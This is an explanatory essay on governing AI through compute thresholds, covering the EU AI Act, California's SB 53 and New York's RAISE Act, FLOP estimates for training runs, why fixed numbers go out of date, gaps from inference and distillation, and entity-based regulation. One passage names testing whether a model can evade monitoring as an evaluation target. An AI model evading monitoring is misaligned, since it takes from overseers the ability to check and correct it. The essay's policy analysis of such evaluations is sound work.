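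Legal scholars tend to ask which part of the AI industry a given rule should target. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish seven kinds of actor, from chip makers to end users, and treat rules as blunter the further they are from the final use. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, by Alanoca and co-authors, separates rules into only two categories, those about applications and those about technology, and puts both models and computing clusters in the second. Gorwa and Veale, who study the whole stack, also belong among these scholars.

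Curl and Rozenshtein leave out the environmental harm of training and running AI, which is the subject of one of Lévesque's current projects. In their map, a data centre is therefore a means of controlling what people do with AI. A law that considered every layer could also regulate data centres because of the water and electricity they use. There is no record of whether Lévesque makes that argument in "Full-Stack AI Regulation".

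Lévesque seems closest to the legal scholars, although none of these writers is known to cite her on compute. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* thanks her for her expertise and cites "Smoke and Mirrors?" (under the name "Mariann Lévesque"), but for its points on legislative gaps and corporate influence. The 2024 works by Sastry, Heim, Bernabei and Vipra appeared before she shared her first full-stack draft in May 2025.

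Lévesque's clearest recorded statement about chips comes from the Guardian article, where she and Alanoca describe American AI policy as "a strategic choice about where to intervene". They find it hard to justify a hands-off approach to societal harms when Washington readily intervenes on chips for national security. They also count export controls and trade policy as regulation. She is not on record as supporting or opposing a chip registry, know-your-customer rules or on-chip controls.

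Her complaint does bear on one safeguard that Sastry and colleagues propose, which is to reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. A government that did only this would produce the imbalance that she and Alanoca criticise. Sastry and colleagues would presumably agree, since they say compute is only one part of AI governance.

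## What compute thresholds can and cannot do

The compute threshold is one of the few proposals for governing AI through compute that have become law. It puts duties on the developers of models with high training compute, rather than restricting who may own the chips as an export control does.

### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

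According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has. Under the Act's recitals, developers are expected to know before training ends whether they will meet the threshold, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

The provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. A developer that had wasted most of its compute on a failed training method might do this by citing poor test results. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability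 and access to tools among the criteria.

The Commission can change the number without a new Act. When better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary, it must amend the number by delegated act, a decision that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the Service Desk's text. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

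The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, shows that the rules for high-risk applications will now take effect as late as August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

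The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers above that line had to report their training runs, security and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order, ending that duty, but California adopted the same number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

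| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
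| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

### Two training runs on either side of the line

A developer can estimate its total before it switches on a single chip, using the earlier rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it. The model crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but nobody thinks it becomes dangerous at that point. The line is arbitrary, like a speed limit, which is tolerable if the number is roughly right and the consequences of crossing it are proportionate.

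The result also depends on which compute the law counts. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used to improve the model after its initial training and before release. If the developer of the smaller run used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. California's definition includes this later training too.

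Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction enters the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is half the training compute of the model above, even though this model has ten times as many parameters.

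### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of roughly six each year. They describe their estimates of this rate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

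At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It will fall below 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The estimate is uncertain, but a slower rate only postpones the problem. At threefold a year, the same drop would take about 25 months.

Anthropic's chief science officer has since disclosed training figures of a kind that laboratories usually keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, adds that the totals reportedly include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models could have used more, because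 the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

Even so, most of Anthropic's new models were trained with less compute than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

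David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. He expects the costs to fall hardest on smaller developers and so help the large laboratories.

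Sacks made the second remark on 30 November, and Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts it. The largest training runs may well be near 10²⁷ FLOP, but some models that advance the field are much closer to 10²⁵ than he suggests. His point about start-ups is stronger as a forecast than as a description of the present. At the 2024 chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $52 million. Few start-ups can spend that much, but more could afford such a run if chips became cheaper.

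Bertuzzi's critics and McCandlish both think a current threshold is out of date, but for opposite reasons. As developers buy more chips, more models pass a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods also make it possible to build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the law is aimed at the leading models or at a fixed level of danger.

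The AI Act leans towards targeting the leading models, since the Commission wants the threshold to keep singling out "the most advanced models". Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would be risky even for that purpose, because Kaplan's figures suggest it would miss some of those models. Lowering it indefinitely wouldn't work either. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, the EU would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²² in less than four years to keep tracking that level. That is a tenth of the compute at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

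### Capability that the training total misses

Even an up-to-date threshold would measure only training compute. Ansari (2026) compared the EU rule, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach in *Beyond Training*, and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

A developer can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model answers a chemistry question in 2,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Running 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times as much. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is still 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

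Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and the amount of training compute that inference can replace surely varies between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to recognise, as with computer code, which can be tested by running it.

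Ansari lists four ways to get around a threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: using extra inference, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components from existing models, and expanding an already trained model. A law can address some of these by adding the compute from earlier stages to the total. It can't do that with inference, because the developer doesn't know at release how much compute customers will use.

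Rules on deployment could fill part of the gap. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or limiting inference, and found that the technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial use. But the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of the company running the model, and none was adequate against a well-resourced state. They also raise a more serious privacy problem than a threshold does, because a regulator that monitors inference may learn what people ask.

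Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". For example, a teacher with a trillion parameters might be trained on 30 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens of worked answers with it would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those answers and 4 trillion other tokens would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's total, including the compute used to generate the answers, would be 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under every threshold in force. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering students of frontier models if the students cost more than $5 million to make.

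Some harmful systems need very little compute. The biased hiring program discussed earlier might run on a single computer. A small model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A lower threshold for a risky field makes sense, but lawmakers have to know which fields are risky. For biased hiring, no compute threshold is useful, and the law should apply to how the program is used.

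### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these limits. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. More compute has generally meant more capability, and compute is easy to measure and can be calculated before training begins. But they think the safety measures a developer has to take should depend on what the model can do, not on how much compute was used to train it.

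Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, likewise want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside a threshold. Ansari similarly calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient, and cites a framework by Erben and colleagues for measuring and updating the European threshold. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is more sceptical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

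Hooker's argument is decisive against using a compute threshold alone to decide which models are dangerous. It is weaker against using one as a first filter, since compute can then be a rough guide to danger if a later stage corrects the mistakes. Harmless models above the threshold are easier to correct for, because their providers have good reason to contest the classification and the AI Act gives them a procedure for doing so. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no such reason to come forward, so the regulator must find the model on its own. This favours a fairly low threshold with light initial duties, such as notification and a standard set of tests. Sacks's worry about small developers would then depend more on the price of the tests than on the level of the threshold.

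No single measurement is an obvious replacement for compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A limit on FLOP, by contrast, can cover reinforcement learning if the law is drafted to count it.

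Capability tests are more direct, but they can only be run once a model exists, when the developer has already spent the money and may be using the model internally. Anthropic would combine assessments of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of developing new systems is done by AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratory's internal processes. A regulator would learn far more from this than from a FLOP count, but it would be far too expensive to apply to every model, so a cheaper screen has to come first.

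### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy writer Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law first single out large AI developers as companies, instead of starting with a compute threshold. One possible trigger is how much a company spends on AI research and development. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole rather than approve each loan.

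This avoids several of the problems above. A large laboratory couldn't escape its duties by stopping a training run at 16 trillion tokens, training a student model by distillation or shifting compute from training to inference. The regulator could also look at matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security, how the company treats whistle-blowers and how it uses unreleased models internally. Start-ups would be exempt until they grew, which answers much of Sacks's complaint.

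A spending trigger would miss a small company with a powerful model, for the same reason that a compute threshold would. Such companies will become more common if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. A spending figure also goes out of date, and a company can divide its work among affiliates to stay below it unless the law counts their spending together.

SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. Its basic duties apply to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the heavier duties concern models above the compute threshold, so a very large company could release a capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and seemingly owe no safety report for it. Requiring developers to meet only one of the tests would close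 that gap. The law would then cover every advanced model from the largest developers, plus any model from anyone else above a compute threshold.

### Thresholds in a full-stack approach

Lévesque has not publicly stated a position on compute thresholds. Her CV lists a 2025 talk on "AI Safety Frameworks", the kind of document that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, but the title doesn't show whether she thinks that requirement should depend on FLOP. The discussion below is an inference from the idea of full-stack regulation, not a report of her view.

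A full-stack law would have little reason to rely on one number at one layer. A compute threshold would identify models that need testing, and rules about use would protect a job applicant rejected by a program of any size. Duties on large developers would cover conduct that isn't reflected in any single model's FLOP count.

The physical layer could also make the threshold more reliable. Regulators now depend largely on developers to report their own training compute. A cloud provider's billing records offer a rough check. If a developer reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but had rented enough chip-hours for 5 × 10²⁵, the regulator would have a reason to ask what the rest was for. There might be an innocent explanation, since laboratories also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. The check would not work for a company that owns its data centres, unless the law required it to keep similar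 records.
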